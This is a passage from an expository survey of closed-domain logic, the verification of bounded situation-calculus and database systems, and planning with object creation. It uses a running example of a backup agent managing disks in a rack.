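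Herbrand semantics also lacks compactness, so an infinite set of premises can have consequences that no finite subset of it has, as in the earlier example of p(0), p(s(0)), p(s(s(0))) and so on. Genesereth and Kao consider this harmless because people work with finite sets in practice. However, finite sets can also cause problems, as the polynomial example shows.

### Arithmetic from six axioms

The same strength makes it possible to describe the natural numbers completely. Six of Hinrichs and Genesereth's axioms are enough, where Add(x, y, z) means x + y = z and Mult(x, y, z) means x · y = z:

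1. Add(0, y, y)
2. Add(x, y, z) → Add(s(x), y, s(z))
3. Add(x, y, z) ∧ Add(x, y, w) → z = w
4. Mult(0, y, 0)
5. Mult(x, y, z) ∧ Add(z, y, w) → Mult(s(x), y, w)
6. Mult(x, y, z) ∧ Mult(x, y, w) → z = w

The first two axioms yield the correct sum for any two numerals, and the third excludes every other sum. The last three do the same for products. With 0 as the only constant and s as the only function, the axioms therefore have exactly one Herbrand model, so they entail every true sentence of arithmetic. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms that an algorithm can list does this in ordinary logic.

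Both assumptions are essential. Without domain closure, the axioms also have models with extra, unnamed numbers. Without unique names, they also hold for the hours on a clock, where twelve steps from 0 lead back to 0, so each hour has infinitely many names.

Domain closure makes an induction axiom unnecessary, because the domain contains only the numerals. Cohen and colleagues note that Peano's axioms therefore have the same consequences in Herbrand structures with or without the induction scheme.

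(Hinrichs and Genesereth's separate axioms for "less than" need a small correction. All four are also true of "less than or equal to", so they leave open whether 0 < 0. Adding ¬(x < x) settles this.)

Genesereth and Kao use the numerals to define reachability, which no finite set of ordinary sentences can define for infinite networks. Suppose link(x, y) means that disk x sends its data directly to disk y. They introduce a helper relation that counts rounds:

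- reach(x, z, 0) ↔ link(x, z)
- reach(x, z, s(n)) ↔ reach(x, z, n) ∨ ∃y (reach(x, y, n) ∧ reach(y, z, n))

Each round doubles the length of the chains it covers. Disk z is reachable from x if reach(x, z, n) is true for some n. In ordinary logic, n could be an unnamed object, and reach(x, z, n) could then be true even if no chain connects x to z. Domain closure is supposed to exclude this.

However, the definition works as printed only if 0 is the only constant and s the only function symbol. If the vocabulary also contains D1, then n can be D1, and neither axiom restricts reach(x, z, D1), so some Herbrand models count unconnected disks as connected. Adding ¬reach(x, z, D1) fixes the problem for D1, but each further constant needs its own axiom. If somebody mounts D3 without adding one, the definition of reachability fails, even though D3 has nothing to do with counting rounds.

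Genesereth and Kao also argue for Herbrand semantics on educational grounds. When they wrote in 2015, Stanford's logic course had used Herbrand semantics for three years, after 20 years with the ordinary semantics. They report that students complained less after the change and did better on the same questions about semantics. They give no scores. Because they compare students from different years, other changes to the course could account for part of the improvement.

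### Proof rules for a closed domain

When a theorem prover introduces a Skolem constant for a supposed counterexample, it adds an object to the Herbrand universe. Horbach and Weidenbach illustrate the effect with a relation G and two clauses:

G(s(0), 0), G(x, y) → G(s(x), s(y)).

G(s(x), x) is true for every numeral x. But a prover that introduces a new constant c cannot derive G(s(c), c), because the clauses don't apply to c.

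Horbach and Weidenbach instead keep the counterexample as a variable u and eliminate its possible values one by one. For the agent's constraint, the proof is finished once the prover has excluded D1 and D2. For the numerals, the prover has to exclude 0, s(0), s(s(0)) and so on, which never ends unless an extra induction rule covers all the cases at once. Standard provers are already complete for existential conclusions, so these need no new method.

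Cohen and colleagues develop two proof systems that are complete for Herbrand semantics but allow infinite proofs. The first derives ∀x φ(x) from proofs of φ(t) for every ground term t, so a proof can be infinitely wide. The second splits a variable into cases, such as "x is 0" and "x is the successor of some x′", and can repeat this forever, so a proof can be infinitely tall. Every infinite branch must keep passing to smaller terms. This rules out circular arguments, because a ground term has only finitely many parts and a counterexample therefore cannot keep shrinking forever.

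A computer needs finite proofs, so Cohen and colleagues also give a finite version of each system. The finite version of the wide system uses induction. If D1 and D2 are encrypted, and every copy of something encrypted is encrypted, then by induction everything is encrypted, including copy_of(copy_of(D1)). This proof has one case for each constant and function symbol, so a new constant D3 requires another case.

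The system that allows infinitely tall proofs has a cyclic version, in which a branch may end by pointing back to an earlier step. An algorithm can check whether every loop moves to smaller terms in the required way. Cyclic proofs can derive everything the induction rules can, and more in some languages.

The example that separates them, called 2-Hydra, concerns a relation P between numbers. Its premises are:

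- P(0, 0), P(1, 0) and P(x, 1)
- P(x, y) → P(x + 1, y + 2)
- P(y + 1, y) → P(0, y + 2)
- P(x + 1, x) → P(x + 2, 0)

The conclusion is that P holds for every pair. For example, P(0, 4) follows from P(3, 2), which follows from P(2, 0), which follows from P(1, 0). The larger number in each pair falls from 4 to 3, 2 and 1. The same kind of descent works from any starting pair. A cyclic proof can express this argument by returning to the original claim with smaller numbers.

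The induction rules cannot prove the conclusion when the language has only 0, the successor function, P and possibly equality. Cohen and colleagues adapt a structure by Stefano Berardi and Makoto Tatsuta that consists of the natural numbers and a separate copy of the integers. No ground term denotes an element of this copy. The structure satisfies the premises and every instance of the induction rules that the language can express, but not the conclusion, because P fails for some pairs that include an unnamed element.

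The two finite systems prove the same theorems when addition and multiplication are included as relations with their usual axioms. *Schemata, Cyclic Proofs and Herbrand Systems* (2026) shows that an algorithm can translate a class of cyclic proofs, including the one for 2-Hydra, into proof schemata, which are finite descriptions of infinite families of proofs.

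## Verifying systems that keep receiving new objects (2012–2018)

The inductive proof that everything is encrypted needed another case for each new constant. Adding one case for D3 is manageable, but a data centre that keeps replacing worn-out disks would need endless new cases. Even a rack with two bays has infinitely many possible states, because it can hold D1 and D2, then D2 and D3, then D3 and D4, and so on. A program that checks these states one by one never finishes.

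Still, the rack never holds more than two disks at once. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers in databases and in reasoning about action showed that such a limit makes many questions about a system's whole future decidable, even if new objects keep arriving forever.

### Describing the rack in the situation calculus

The situation calculus, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes presented in 1969, is a logical language for describing change. A situation is a history of actions. The constant S₀ stands for the initial situation, and do(a, s) stands for the situation after action a in situation s. Predicates whose truth can change are called fluents and take a situation as their last argument, as in disk(D1, s). Each type of action has a precondition axiom, which specifies when the action is possible. Each fluent has a successor state axiom, which specifies exactly when the fluent is true after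 an action.

Suppose the rack has two types of action. The action replace(x, y) takes out disk x and puts in disk y, which arrives blank. The action copy_to(x) copies the data to x from a disk in the rack that already has it. The preconditions are:

- replace(x, y) is possible in s if and only if disk(x, s) ∧ ¬disk(y, s)
- copy_to(x) is possible in s if and only if disk(x, s) ∧ ∃y holds_copy(y, s)

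The successor state axioms are:

disk(x, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃z a = replace(z, x) ∨ (disk(x, s) ∧ ¬∃y a = replace(x, y))

holds_copy(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = copy_to(x) ∨ (holds_copy(x, s) ∧ ¬∃y a = replace(x, y))

x is a disk in the rack if it has just arrived, or if it was there before and nobody has just taken it out. In S₀, the rack holds exactly two disks, and each holds a copy.

### Bounded action theories

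De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2016), in *Bounded situation calculus action theories*, keep unique names by assuming infinitely many constants that all denote different objects. They drop domain closure, so there may also be unnamed objects. They do close the list of action types, so nothing changes except through a listed type of action. For example, if a disk can fail by itself, the theory needs an action for that failure.

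A theory is bounded by b if, in every situation reachable through possible actions, fewer than b tuples satisfy each fluent. The rack's theory is bounded by 3. In De Giacomo and colleagues' own example, a robot moves items around a warehouse with a loading dock and a fixed number of storage places. Each place holds at most one item, but the warehouse can handle an unlimited number of items over time.

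A bound on the number of objects is easier to justify than domain closure. "The rack holds fewer than three disks" requires no list of names, and it covers unregistered disks too. The backup agent's six facts do not imply any such bound, since they are also true of a rack with a thousand disks. But the agent could get a bound from the number of bays, which it may know without knowing what is in them.

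De Giacomo and colleagues describe three ways to obtain a bounded theory:

- Block any action that would exceed the bound, as a phone does when its photo storage is full.
- Use only actions that remove at least as many tuples as they add, as replace(x, y) does.
- Let facts expire after a fixed number of steps unless something renews them. A robot might forget where an object is if it has not seen the object for a while.

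In the rack's theory, holds_copy also stops being true of a disk when it leaves the rack, even though the disk still holds its data. If holds_copy stayed true, the list of disks with copies could grow forever, and the theory would be unbounded. Since the theory no longer records the copy, the agent treats a returning disk as blank and makes an unnecessary copy. It would be more dangerous to lose the record that a returning disk was faulty.

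### Reducing the rack to twelve states

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a program can verify temporal properties of any bounded theory. They first show that the truth of such a property depends only on the contents of the fluents, so the program can ignore the history that led to them. By a known theorem, the program can also rewrite any first-order question about those contents so that the quantifiers range only over the active domain. The active domain here consists of the objects that occur in some fluent or are named by a constant in the theory's axioms about the initial situation and the actions.

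The next step is to rename objects. Suppose one situation has disks D1 and D2, and only D1 holds a copy. Another has disks D5 and D8, and only D8 holds a copy. Replacing D1 with D8 and D2 with D5 turns the first situation into the second. Every action possible in the first has a counterpart in the second, and the same renaming turns the result of one into the result of the other. Unmentioned names were interchangeable in the spare-names theorem for the same reason, but here the renaming applies to whole states and the states that can follow them.

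Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *First-order μ-calculus over generic transition systems and applications to the situation calculus*, call a system generic if renaming its objects does not otherwise change how it can behave. A rule such as "replace the disk with the lowest serial number first" can make a system non-generic if the order of the numbers comes from outside the logic, because renaming the disks would then change which one must be replaced first.

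Up to renaming, the rack has only three kinds of state, with two copies, one copy or none. But a formula may refer to the same disk in successive states, so the states must record which disk is which. Call the first two disks 1 and 2. If a new disk replaces disk 1, it cannot be labelled 1 immediately, because a formula about the old disk would then be evaluated as if the new disk were the same one. It gets the label 3 instead, whichever of the infinitely many possible disks it is. If disk 2 leaves next, its replacement can be labelled 1, because no fluent is true of the original disk 1 any more.

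Three labels are therefore enough for an endless series of disks. They form three pairs, and each disk in a pair either holds a copy or does not, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 states:

| Copies in the rack | Number of states | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | Replacing either disk leaves one copy |
| One | 6 | Copying gives two; replacing the blank disk leaves one; replacing the other leaves none |
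| None | 3 | Replacing a disk still leaves none |

(If the theory named the first two disks with constants, the program would have to recognize them even after they left, and it would need five labels.)

For any bounded theory, De Giacomo and colleagues give a procedure that builds such a graph from the initial state. In each state, it tries every action on the active objects and on a few others, reusing earlier labels when possible. If the result matches an existing state under a renaming that leaves the previous state's objects unchanged, the procedure adds only an arrow to that state. If an action has at most N parameters and a state has at most b′ active objects, the procedure needs at most 2b′ + N labels. Finitely many labels allow only finitely many states, so the procedure ends. For the rack, this bound is 14 labels, although three are enough.

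The finite graph satisfies the same formulas as the infinite tree of situations. Every step in one has a counterpart in the other, and an object that stays in the state keeps the same counterpart.

### Checking whether the data can be lost

De Giacomo and colleagues express temporal properties in a first-order version of the μ-calculus, which defines sets of states as smallest or largest solutions of equations. For example, let φ mean that two distinct disks hold a copy. The formula

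μZ. (φ ∨ ⟨−⟩Z)

means that φ is reachable. It picks out the smallest set Z that contains every state where φ is true and every state with a possible step into Z.

A program can compute this set on the graph of the rack. It starts with the three states that have two copies, then adds the six states with one copy, because a single copying action in any of them produces a second copy. No step leads from the three states without a copy into the set, so the computation ends with nine states. The agent can always restore its goal from those nine, but not from the other three. The graph also shows that the data disappears if somebody replaces both disks without copying in between.

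If a new precondition allows a replacement only when both disks hold a copy, the three states without a copy become unreachable. The agent can get back to two copies from every remaining state. This holds for every disk that enters the rack, including disks that nobody has named or manufactured yet.

The result still depends on unique names, since the new disk y could otherwise be an alias of the disk in the other bay.

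Verification also works if the agent has incomplete information about the initial situation, as long as that information implies the bound. Suppose the agent knows only that the rack holds two disks and at least one has a copy. Up to renaming, there are two cases, one where a single disk has a copy and one where both do, and the program checks the property in both. In general, there are only finitely many such cases when the number of objects is bounded.

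If the number of places in each predicate is fixed, the method takes time exponential in b, and De Giacomo and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this. A rack with n bays gives (n + 1) · 2ⁿ states, which is 11,264 for ten bays and about 22 million for twenty. The researchers left building a verification tool to future work.

### Databases and business records

Database researchers found similar results for business software. *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues, 2012) studies systems made up of a database and a set of actions that update it. An action can call an external service, such as a web form or a human operator, which may return a value that the database has never contained. Each action drops every value that it does not explicitly copy into the next state.

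Bagheri Hariri and colleagues call a system run-bounded if the number of values that appear over an entire run is limited, and state-bounded if the number in each state is limited. The rack with endless replacements is state-bounded but not run-bounded. For state-bounded systems, they too construct a finite graph by reusing old values, and they prove that verification is decidable for formulas that follow an object only while it stays in the database.

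Without a bound, verification is undecidable in general, even for a property as simple as "p is always true", where p contains no variables. There is a related obstacle in planning with newly created objects.

*Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi, 2013) considers artifacts, which are business records such as purchase orders together with rules for how they change from creation to deletion. Several agents work on the same records, and each may see only part of them, so formulas can describe what an agent knows as well as what happens. For bounded systems in which renaming preserves behaviour, verification is EXPSPACE-complete (EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory). The paper's logic can express less about time than the μ-calculus, but its formulas can still refer to an order after somebody has deleted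 it.

### Following an object after it leaves

The logic of De Giacomo and colleagues does not allow this. They argue that little is lost, because a bounded theory has no facts about an object that has left. For an item that has left the warehouse, "it can come back" is trivially true because anything outside may arrive, and "it will come back whatever happens" is trivially false because other items can keep arriving in its place forever.

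But some formulas about departed objects are not trivial. For example, four different disks can appear in the real rack one after another, but this is false in the graph with three labels. A fourth label would correct the error, but the same statement about five disks would then be false. Every finite graph is wrong about such a formula with one more variable than the graph has labels, so no single finite graph is correct for all formulas that can follow departed objects.

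However, building a graph for a given number of variables is enough. Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues (2016), in *On First-Order mu-Calculus over Situation Calculus Action Theories*, use such graphs to prove that verification is decidable even if a formula can follow objects that have left the current state. Calvanese and colleagues (2018) extend this result to formulas that can pick out any object in the infinite domain, even one that is never in the current state.

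These results contradict an earlier theorem by Bagheri Hariri and colleagues, who had stated that verification is undecidable for state-bounded systems if formulas can follow objects after they depart. Their argument used first-order linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe one run at a time and for which verification of state-bounded systems is indeed undecidable. But they assumed that the first-order μ-calculus can express everything that first-order LTL can, which is true only when formulas have no variables for objects. The 2018 paper by Calvanese and colleagues shows that it cannot.

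| Logic | Objects a formula can follow | Verification of bounded generic systems |
|---|---|---|
| μ-calculus with persistence | Those that stay in the state | Decidable, with one graph for all formulas |
| μ-calculus over active objects | Those present when the formula picks them out, even after they leave | Decidable, with a graph that depends on the number of variables |
| Unrestricted μ-calculus | Any object in the domain | Decidable, with a graph that depends on the number of variables |
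| First-order LTL | Those present when the formula picks them out, along a single run | Undecidable |

The LTL result relates to LTL's ability to express conditions on whole runs. For example, an LTL formula can state what must happen in every run where no removed disk ever returns. Such a condition can connect arbitrarily many moments in one run, although each state stores only a few objects. The μ-calculus cannot fix a single run in this way, because each step in a formula ranges afresh over the possible next states.

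### Can a program check the bound?

De Giacomo and colleagues show that, if the initial situation is within a given bound b, an algorithm can decide whether the theory always stays within b. Their verification method works only for theories already known to be bounded, so they apply it to a modified theory. This theory behaves like the original until some possible action would exceed b, then empties its fluents and blocks all further actions. It is bounded by construction, so the method can determine whether it ever reaches that point.

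Checking the initial description is harder. If it is an arbitrary set of first-order sentences, no algorithm can decide whether all its models are within b. This is not a problem for the rack, because its description explicitly limits the number of disks to two.

If no bound b is proposed, we must ask whether any bound exists. Trying one value after another may never end, as with the number of extra constants in k-belief sets. In *State-Boundedness in Data-Aware Dynamic Systems*, Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2014) prove that this question is undecidable even for databases in which every predicate takes only one argument. Their proof uses Petri nets, in which steps move tokens between places, and represents each place as a predicate and each token as an object. The undecidability comes from steps that can empty a whole place at once. If no single action can empty a predicate in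 this way, the question is decidable but still computationally intractable.

A designer can use a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary for state-boundedness. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues draw a graph of how values move between the tables of a database. A state can grow without limit only if one cycle in the graph keeps generating new values and feeds them into another cycle that keeps copying old ones, so a system without this pattern is state-bounded. The rack fails the test because new disks keep arriving and every disk that stays is copied into the next state, but it is still bounded because each replacement also removes an old disk. A permanent log of removed disks would grow without limit.

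### Bounds on what an agent believes

An agent with an incomplete inventory may be unable to put an upper limit on how many disks exist, but there are two ways to bound its knowledge instead. One is to limit the number of tuples that the agent considers possible for each fluent, as De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi do in *Bounded Epistemic Situation Calculus Theories* (2013). An agent that cannot rule out a thousand unregistered disks needs a bound above a thousand. If the agent's initial knowledge satisfies the limit and the theory of the world preserves boundedness, the limit holds in every later situation.

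In *Progression and Verification of Situation Calculus Agents with Bounded Beliefs*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues limit only the number of tuples that the agent's beliefs entail. The backup agent can satisfy this condition with D1 and D2 as its only known disks, even if its beliefs allow any number of others. Their method verifies runs in which the agent takes only actions it believes are possible and learns from its sensors. The agent can scan for unregistered disks as it works, and the proof covers whatever the scan might find, provided that the number of disks the agent knows about at any one time stays within the bound.

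## Planning when actions create objects (2009–2026)

Verification checks what can happen under a system's rules, while a planner searches for actions that achieve a goal. If the backup agent must install a disk before it can make a second copy, its plan has to refer to a disk that does not exist when planning begins. The standard planning language has no direct way to refer to such an object.

### PDDL's fixed list of objects

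Most planners read tasks written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A task defines types of action, each with parameters, preconditions and effects, and lists the objects, the initial facts and a goal. Actions can change the facts but can't add or remove objects. A state is a set of ground atoms, much like a Herbrand interpretation, and any atom outside the set is false. In *Automated Planning with Incomplete Open World Models*, Soutchanski (2026) describes domain closure as built into PDDL.

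People who need new objects in PDDL declare spare names in advance. In *Automatic Compilation of Objects to Counters in Automatic Planning*, de la Rosa and Fuentetaja illustrate this with a robot waiter that halves pizzas, halves the pieces again, and has to serve every guest a slice of the same size. Each spare name starts with the property "does not exist". Cutting a slice removes that property from two spare names and gives them a size and a place.

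Someone has to decide how many names to declare, and working out the number is already part of solving the problem. Serving two pizzas to eight guests takes 14 names: two for the whole pizzas, four for the halves and eight for the quarters. With too few names, the planner correctly reports that no plan exists for the declared objects, even though the actual pizzas can be cut into enough pieces.

Declaring too many names slows planning. A cut involves three slice names, the old one and two new ones. With 14 names, there are 14 × 13 × 12 = 2,184 ways to choose them, and with 28 names there are 19,656. Most of these choices are equivalent. At the start, for example, 12 names are free, so the planner can name the first two halves in 12 × 11 = 132 ways that differ only in the names. De la Rosa and Fuentetaja found that the leading planners of the time could handle at most 14 slices.

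### Early ways around the list

In 2009, Jörg Hoffmann and colleagues encountered this problem in web-service composition, where a program chains online services together. A call to a service can return something new, such as a reservation, so they allowed actions to create objects. They showed that no algorithm can then decide, for every task, whether a plan exists.

De la Rosa and Fuentetaja avoided this result with a program that replaces individually named slices with counters, such as the number of quarter slices on tray T1. Picking up a quarter slice from T1 lowers that counter by one and raises the counter for quarter slices in the robot's hand. After the planner finds a plan, the program generates as many slice names as the plan needs. They published a full account of the method in 2016.

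The method works only if the names are irrelevant. The goal must not mention them, and each relation must give an object at most one value, as "is on tray" does for a slice. The method does not work for trucks that each carry several packages, because a count of trucks does not record which packages are together.

The counter method scaled better than planning with spare names on three of the four types of task tested. On the pizza tasks, it solved problems with three pizzas and 12 guests, while the best planner with spare names solved problems only up to two pizzas and eight guests.

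In 2019, Stefan Edelkamp, Alberto Lluch-Lafuente and Ionut Moraru approached object creation through model checking, which explores the states that a program can reach.

### Adding object creation to PDDL

Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Object Creation*, extended PDDL itself with two keywords, :new and :remove. The backup agent could use the first to install a disk in a free bay:

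```
(:action install
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (free ?b)
  :effect (and (not (free ?b))
               (:new (?d) (and (disk ?d) (in ?d ?b)))))
```

The bay ?b is a parameter, so the planner must choose an existing bay. Instead of taking the disk ?d as a parameter, the action uses the keyword :new to create an object outside the current list, which ?d refers to in the rest of the effect.

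Each state now has its own finite list of objects, U, as well as its own facts. To apply an action, the planner works out four sets: new objects, removed objects, added facts and deleted facts. The next state follows in two steps:

1. Take U, delete the removed objects and add the new ones.
2. Take the old facts, delete the deleted ones, add the added ones, and keep only facts whose objects are all on the new list.

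Removing a disk therefore deletes every fact about it. This makes constants awkward, since a constant could remain after the object it names is gone. Corrêa and colleagues leave constants out of their logic and represent a name such as D1 by a property that only one object has. If that object is removed, every atom about D1 becomes false.

A new disk is always different from every disk already on the list, so an agent with one copy can reach its goal of two distinct copies by installing a disk and copying the data. The constraint that every disk is encrypted also applies to the new disk, so it is false from installation until the agent encrypts that disk. The list changes from one state to the next, but domain closure still holds in every state because each state's list is complete by definition. This extension therefore cannot represent a disk that was in the rack all along but that nobody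 registered.

### Choosing fresh names

A planner has infinitely many possible labels for a new object, and the choice does not affect what the agent can do next. Corrêa and colleagues number the objects and give each new one the smallest unused number.

This still produces duplicate states. Suppose the list contains objects 1 and 2, and the agent installs a tape drive and a solid-state drive. Whichever it installs first becomes object 3, and the other becomes object 4. The two orders lead to states that are the same up to renaming, but a planner that compares labels will explore both. Five different devices can be installed in 5! = 120 orders, which give 120 versions of one state. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that detects all such matches. Corrêa and colleagues suggested approximate methods but did not implement any.

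New objects also interfere with a common way of guiding the search, which is to prefer states with a combination of facts the planner has not seen before. Every new object brings new facts, so the planner could keep creating objects forever. Corrêa and colleagues therefore made the search ignore facts about new objects when measuring novelty.

They compared this version of their planner, Powerlifted, with planners that used pre-declared objects. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The table shows how many tasks each one solved.

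| Tasks | Powerlifted with object creation | Powerlifted with declared objects | Fast Downward with declared objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster management (20) | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Proofs about commutative rings (15) | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Logistics company (20) | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| Settlers (20) | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| All 75, novelty search | 46 | 42 | 32 |
| All 75, breadth-first search | 11 | 19 | 21 |

With novelty search, planning with object creation solves more tasks than planning with declared objects only because of the logistics tasks. Without them, it solves 28 tasks, compared with 34 for declared objects. In the logistics tasks, a company can buy trucks, but a single truck is always enough to deliver everything. A search that ignores new trucks therefore suits these tasks, though it can produce poor plans, in some cases with more than 100 steps when the best plan had 10.

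The comparison also favours declared objects in one respect, because somebody had already chosen the number. In cluster management, for example, the declared version came with five processors. A user with a new task would have to guess how many to declare.

### Why no algorithm can always decide

Corrêa and colleagues prove that planning with object creation is undecidable by showing that a plan can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each tape cell is an object. Facts record the symbol in each cell, the order of the cells, the position of the head and the machine's current state.

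At the start, only the tape cells that hold the input exist. Most actions move the head between existing cells. When the head moves right from the last cell, the action creates another cell containing a blank symbol. The goal is for the Turing machine to reach its accepting state, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. No algorithm can decide whether a plan exists for every machine and input.

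A planner can still find every plan that exists. Each state has finitely many objects, so it allows finitely many actions (up to the names of new objects), and the planner can try all plans with one action, then all plans with two, and so on. But if there is no plan, the search may never end unless the user limits how many actions a plan can have.

The search can also end if the number of objects in each state is limited, as in bounded action theories. For this to work, the planner must reuse the labels of removed objects and skip states it has already explored.

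### Actions that never delete anything

Planners often estimate how far a state is from the goal by solving a simplified task in which actions add facts but never delete any. In ordinary planning, this task is much easier than the original. In *Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable*, Corrêa (2025) shows that when actions can create objects, no algorithm can decide whether even the simplified task has a plan.

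The proof uses Datalog±, a rule language in which a rule can require a new object to exist. For example, this rule requires every backup to have a backup of its own:

∃z backup_of(z, y) ← backup_of(y, x).

Starting from backup_of(D2, D1), the chase adds a null for a backup of D2, another for a backup of that backup, and so on without end. No algorithm can decide, for every set of facts and rules, whether the chase ever derives a given ground atom, a result that goes back to Catriel Beeri and Moshe Vardi in 1984.

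Corrêa translates this question into a planning task:

1. The facts become the initial state.
2. Each rule becomes an action. The right side becomes its precondition and the left side its effect.
3. Variables on the right side become parameters. The variables under "there exists" become new objects.
4. The given atom becomes the goal.

In the example, the action takes any x and y for which backup_of(y, x) is true, creates an object z, and adds backup_of(z, y). The chase does the same when it applies the rule, so each chase sequence that derives the atom is also a plan.

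The converse needs another argument because the chase applies a rule only once to the same x and y, whereas a plan can repeat the action and create a second object, z′. Corrêa shows that the repetition is unnecessary. Every fact that the action adds about z′ is already true of z, and nothing deletes it. The planner can therefore remove the second action and replace z′ with z in the rest of the plan. The goal still holds because it mentions only constants from the task. Repeating this step turns any plan into one that corresponds to a chase sequence.

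An infinite supply of constants would not cause the same difficulty. Corrêa notes that planning with infinitely many constants and a finite initial state becomes decidable when actions delete nothing. Actions can then reuse one otherwise unused constant in place of all the others. By contrast, an action that creates an object must introduce a different one each time, with no properties except those the action gives it.

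Corrêa suggests restoring a finite problem by treating all objects created by the same type of action as one object. By the homomorphism argument for merged names, this preserves every positive precondition and goal, so the original task has no plan if the merged task has none. The merged task may still have a plan when the original does not, so its plans give only a rough estimate of the distance to the goal. Another option is to look for tasks whose rules belong to a decidable fragment of Datalog±, such as guarded rules.

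### Plans that work whatever else exists

In these extensions of PDDL, the planner must still know every fact about the initial state. Soutchanski and Liu (2025), in *Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains*, drop both this requirement and the list of objects. They use infinitely many constants, each standing for a different object, as in Levesque's proper knowledge bases. The initial information is a finite set of ground atoms, each marked true or false, and everything else is unknown.

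They call their problem bounded proper planning. It has four restrictions:

- A precondition is a conjunction of atoms and inequalities, and every variable in it must occur in at least one atom.
- The effects of an action depend only on its parameters, though they can include values computed from them, such as the sum of two numbers.
- The goal is a "there exists" sentence with the same kind of conjunction inside.
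- The plan has at most N actions.

A solution is a single sequence of actions that is possible and reaches the goal in every model of the initial information.

The first restriction keeps the search finite. A planner can use an action only if its precondition is certainly true, so every parameter must appear in a known fact, and there are finitely many of those. The restriction also excludes the two-bay rack's replace(x, y) action, which requires y *not* to be in the rack and so leaves infinitely many candidates for y. New objects in this framework must be computed from known ones.

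The agent's goal of two distinct copies has the right form, but its constraint that every disk is encrypted does not, because it contains "for all". Babaian and Schmolze had developed PSIPOP, a planning algorithm for universal goals, based on their PSIPLAN language.

### Slicing a pizza without a guest list

Soutchanski adapts the pizza problem to this setting. The goal is now to serve two different people slices of equal size, and the numbers of people, trays and slices are unknown. A slice is a pair of angles, so cutting the slice from 0° to 100° gives one from 0° to 50° and one from 50° to 100°. The planner does not need spare names for slices because it can compute the new angles.

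The initial facts are:

- Ken, Bob and Sue are people, and none of them has received a slice yet.
- T1, T2 and T3 are trays.
- T1 holds a slice from 0° to 100°.
- T2 does not hold a slice from 10° to 40°.

T2 may hold other slices, and nothing is known about the contents of T3. There may also be other people and trays. Three actions are enough:

| Action | Slices known to be on T1 | People known to have a slice |
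|---|---|---|
| Start | 0°–100° | None |
| Cut the slice on T1 in half | 0°–50° and 50°–100° | None |
| Serve Bob the first half | 50°–100° | Bob (50°) |
| Serve Sue the second half | None | Bob (50°) and Sue (50°) |

(Soutchanski defines the size of a slice as the difference between its angles, but the printed axiom adds them. Bob would then have 50° and Sue 150°, and the plan would fail.)

This plan works in every model, including those with infinitely many trays. It depends on unique names, because if Bob and Sue named the same person, that person would get both slices and the goal would be false.

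If we delete the fact that T1 holds a slice and keep the others, the remaining facts have a model in which no tray holds anything, so no plan can begin. Adding the fact that *some* tray holds a slice would not help. Every model would then have a plan, but the first action would have to name a particular tray and slice, and no choice is right in all models. The planner cannot look at the trays first because it has no actions for observing.

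Bounded proper planning is also easier to solve because a sequence of actions works in every model exactly when it works in the smallest model, where only the atoms marked true hold at the start. A sequence that works in every model works in the smallest, since that is one of them. A sequence that works in the smallest model also works in any larger one, because each action adds and deletes the same atoms in both, so everything true in the smallest model stays true in the larger one. Preconditions and goals contain no negated atoms, so the extra facts cannot make them false.

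Under these restrictions, a planner can apply the closed-world assumption to the initial facts and still find only plans that are valid in an open world. The facts marked false, such as the one about T2, do not affect which plans are valid. A failed search means that the goal cannot be reached within N actions if the world is closed, but if the world is open, it means only that no single plan is certain to work.

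### Why finitely many spare constants suffice

The planner evaluates preconditions and goals with Levesque's procedure V, which needs at most one spare constant for each quantifier because unmentioned constants are interchangeable. For n queries with at most q quantifiers each, n · q spare constants are enough. Soutchanski extends this argument to a whole search. The planner starts with finitely many facts, so it has finitely many possible first actions. Each action creates finitely many objects, so there are still finitely many facts and finitely many possible second actions. After N steps, the planner has evaluated finitely many queries about finitely many objects.

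The user can't list these objects before planning, because they depend on the actions that the planner tries. In the spare-names theorem, by contrast, the form of the sentences fixes the number of extra names in advance. Bounded action theories limit how many objects a state may contain, but Soutchanski and Liu only need to limit the number of actions.

Spare constants never change the answer to one of the planner's own queries from "unknown" to "yes". Every variable in these queries occurs in an unnegated atom, and no such atom is known to be true of an unmentioned constant. This is another reason why the planner can search using known facts alone.

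For every predicate, the planner keeps a list of atoms known to be true and a list of atoms known to be false. After each action, it moves the atoms that the action made false to the false list and those it made true to the true list. Soutchanski and Liu describe an object as created when its constant first enters these lists, and as destroyed when its constant drops out of them. Under their update rule, however, no constant drops out, because a deleted atom stays on the false list. For example, the slice from 0° to 100° is gone after the cut, but the planner still records that it is not on the tray.

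### Results and failures

Soutchanski and Liu's algorithm searches through sequences of actions, ordering them by length plus an estimate of how many actions remain. They prove that it is sound and complete for plans within the length bound N. The printed version discards sequences of exactly N actions, so the user has to set N one higher than the length of the longest plan wanted.

They tested it on a version of the number round from the British television show *Countdown*. The task is to reach a target number from the numbers held in several counters. Each action adds or multiplies the numbers in two counters, stores the result in one of them and makes the other unavailable. If counter 1 holds 4 and counter 2 holds 5, one multiplication reaches 20, however many unknown counters there are. If the only information is that counter 1 does not hold 4 and counter 2 does not hold 5, no single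 action is possible in every model.

In the 2025 experiments, the planner found two-action plans in less than a second. With four counters, it found three-action plans within five minutes, but with more than four counters, it found no plans within ten minutes.

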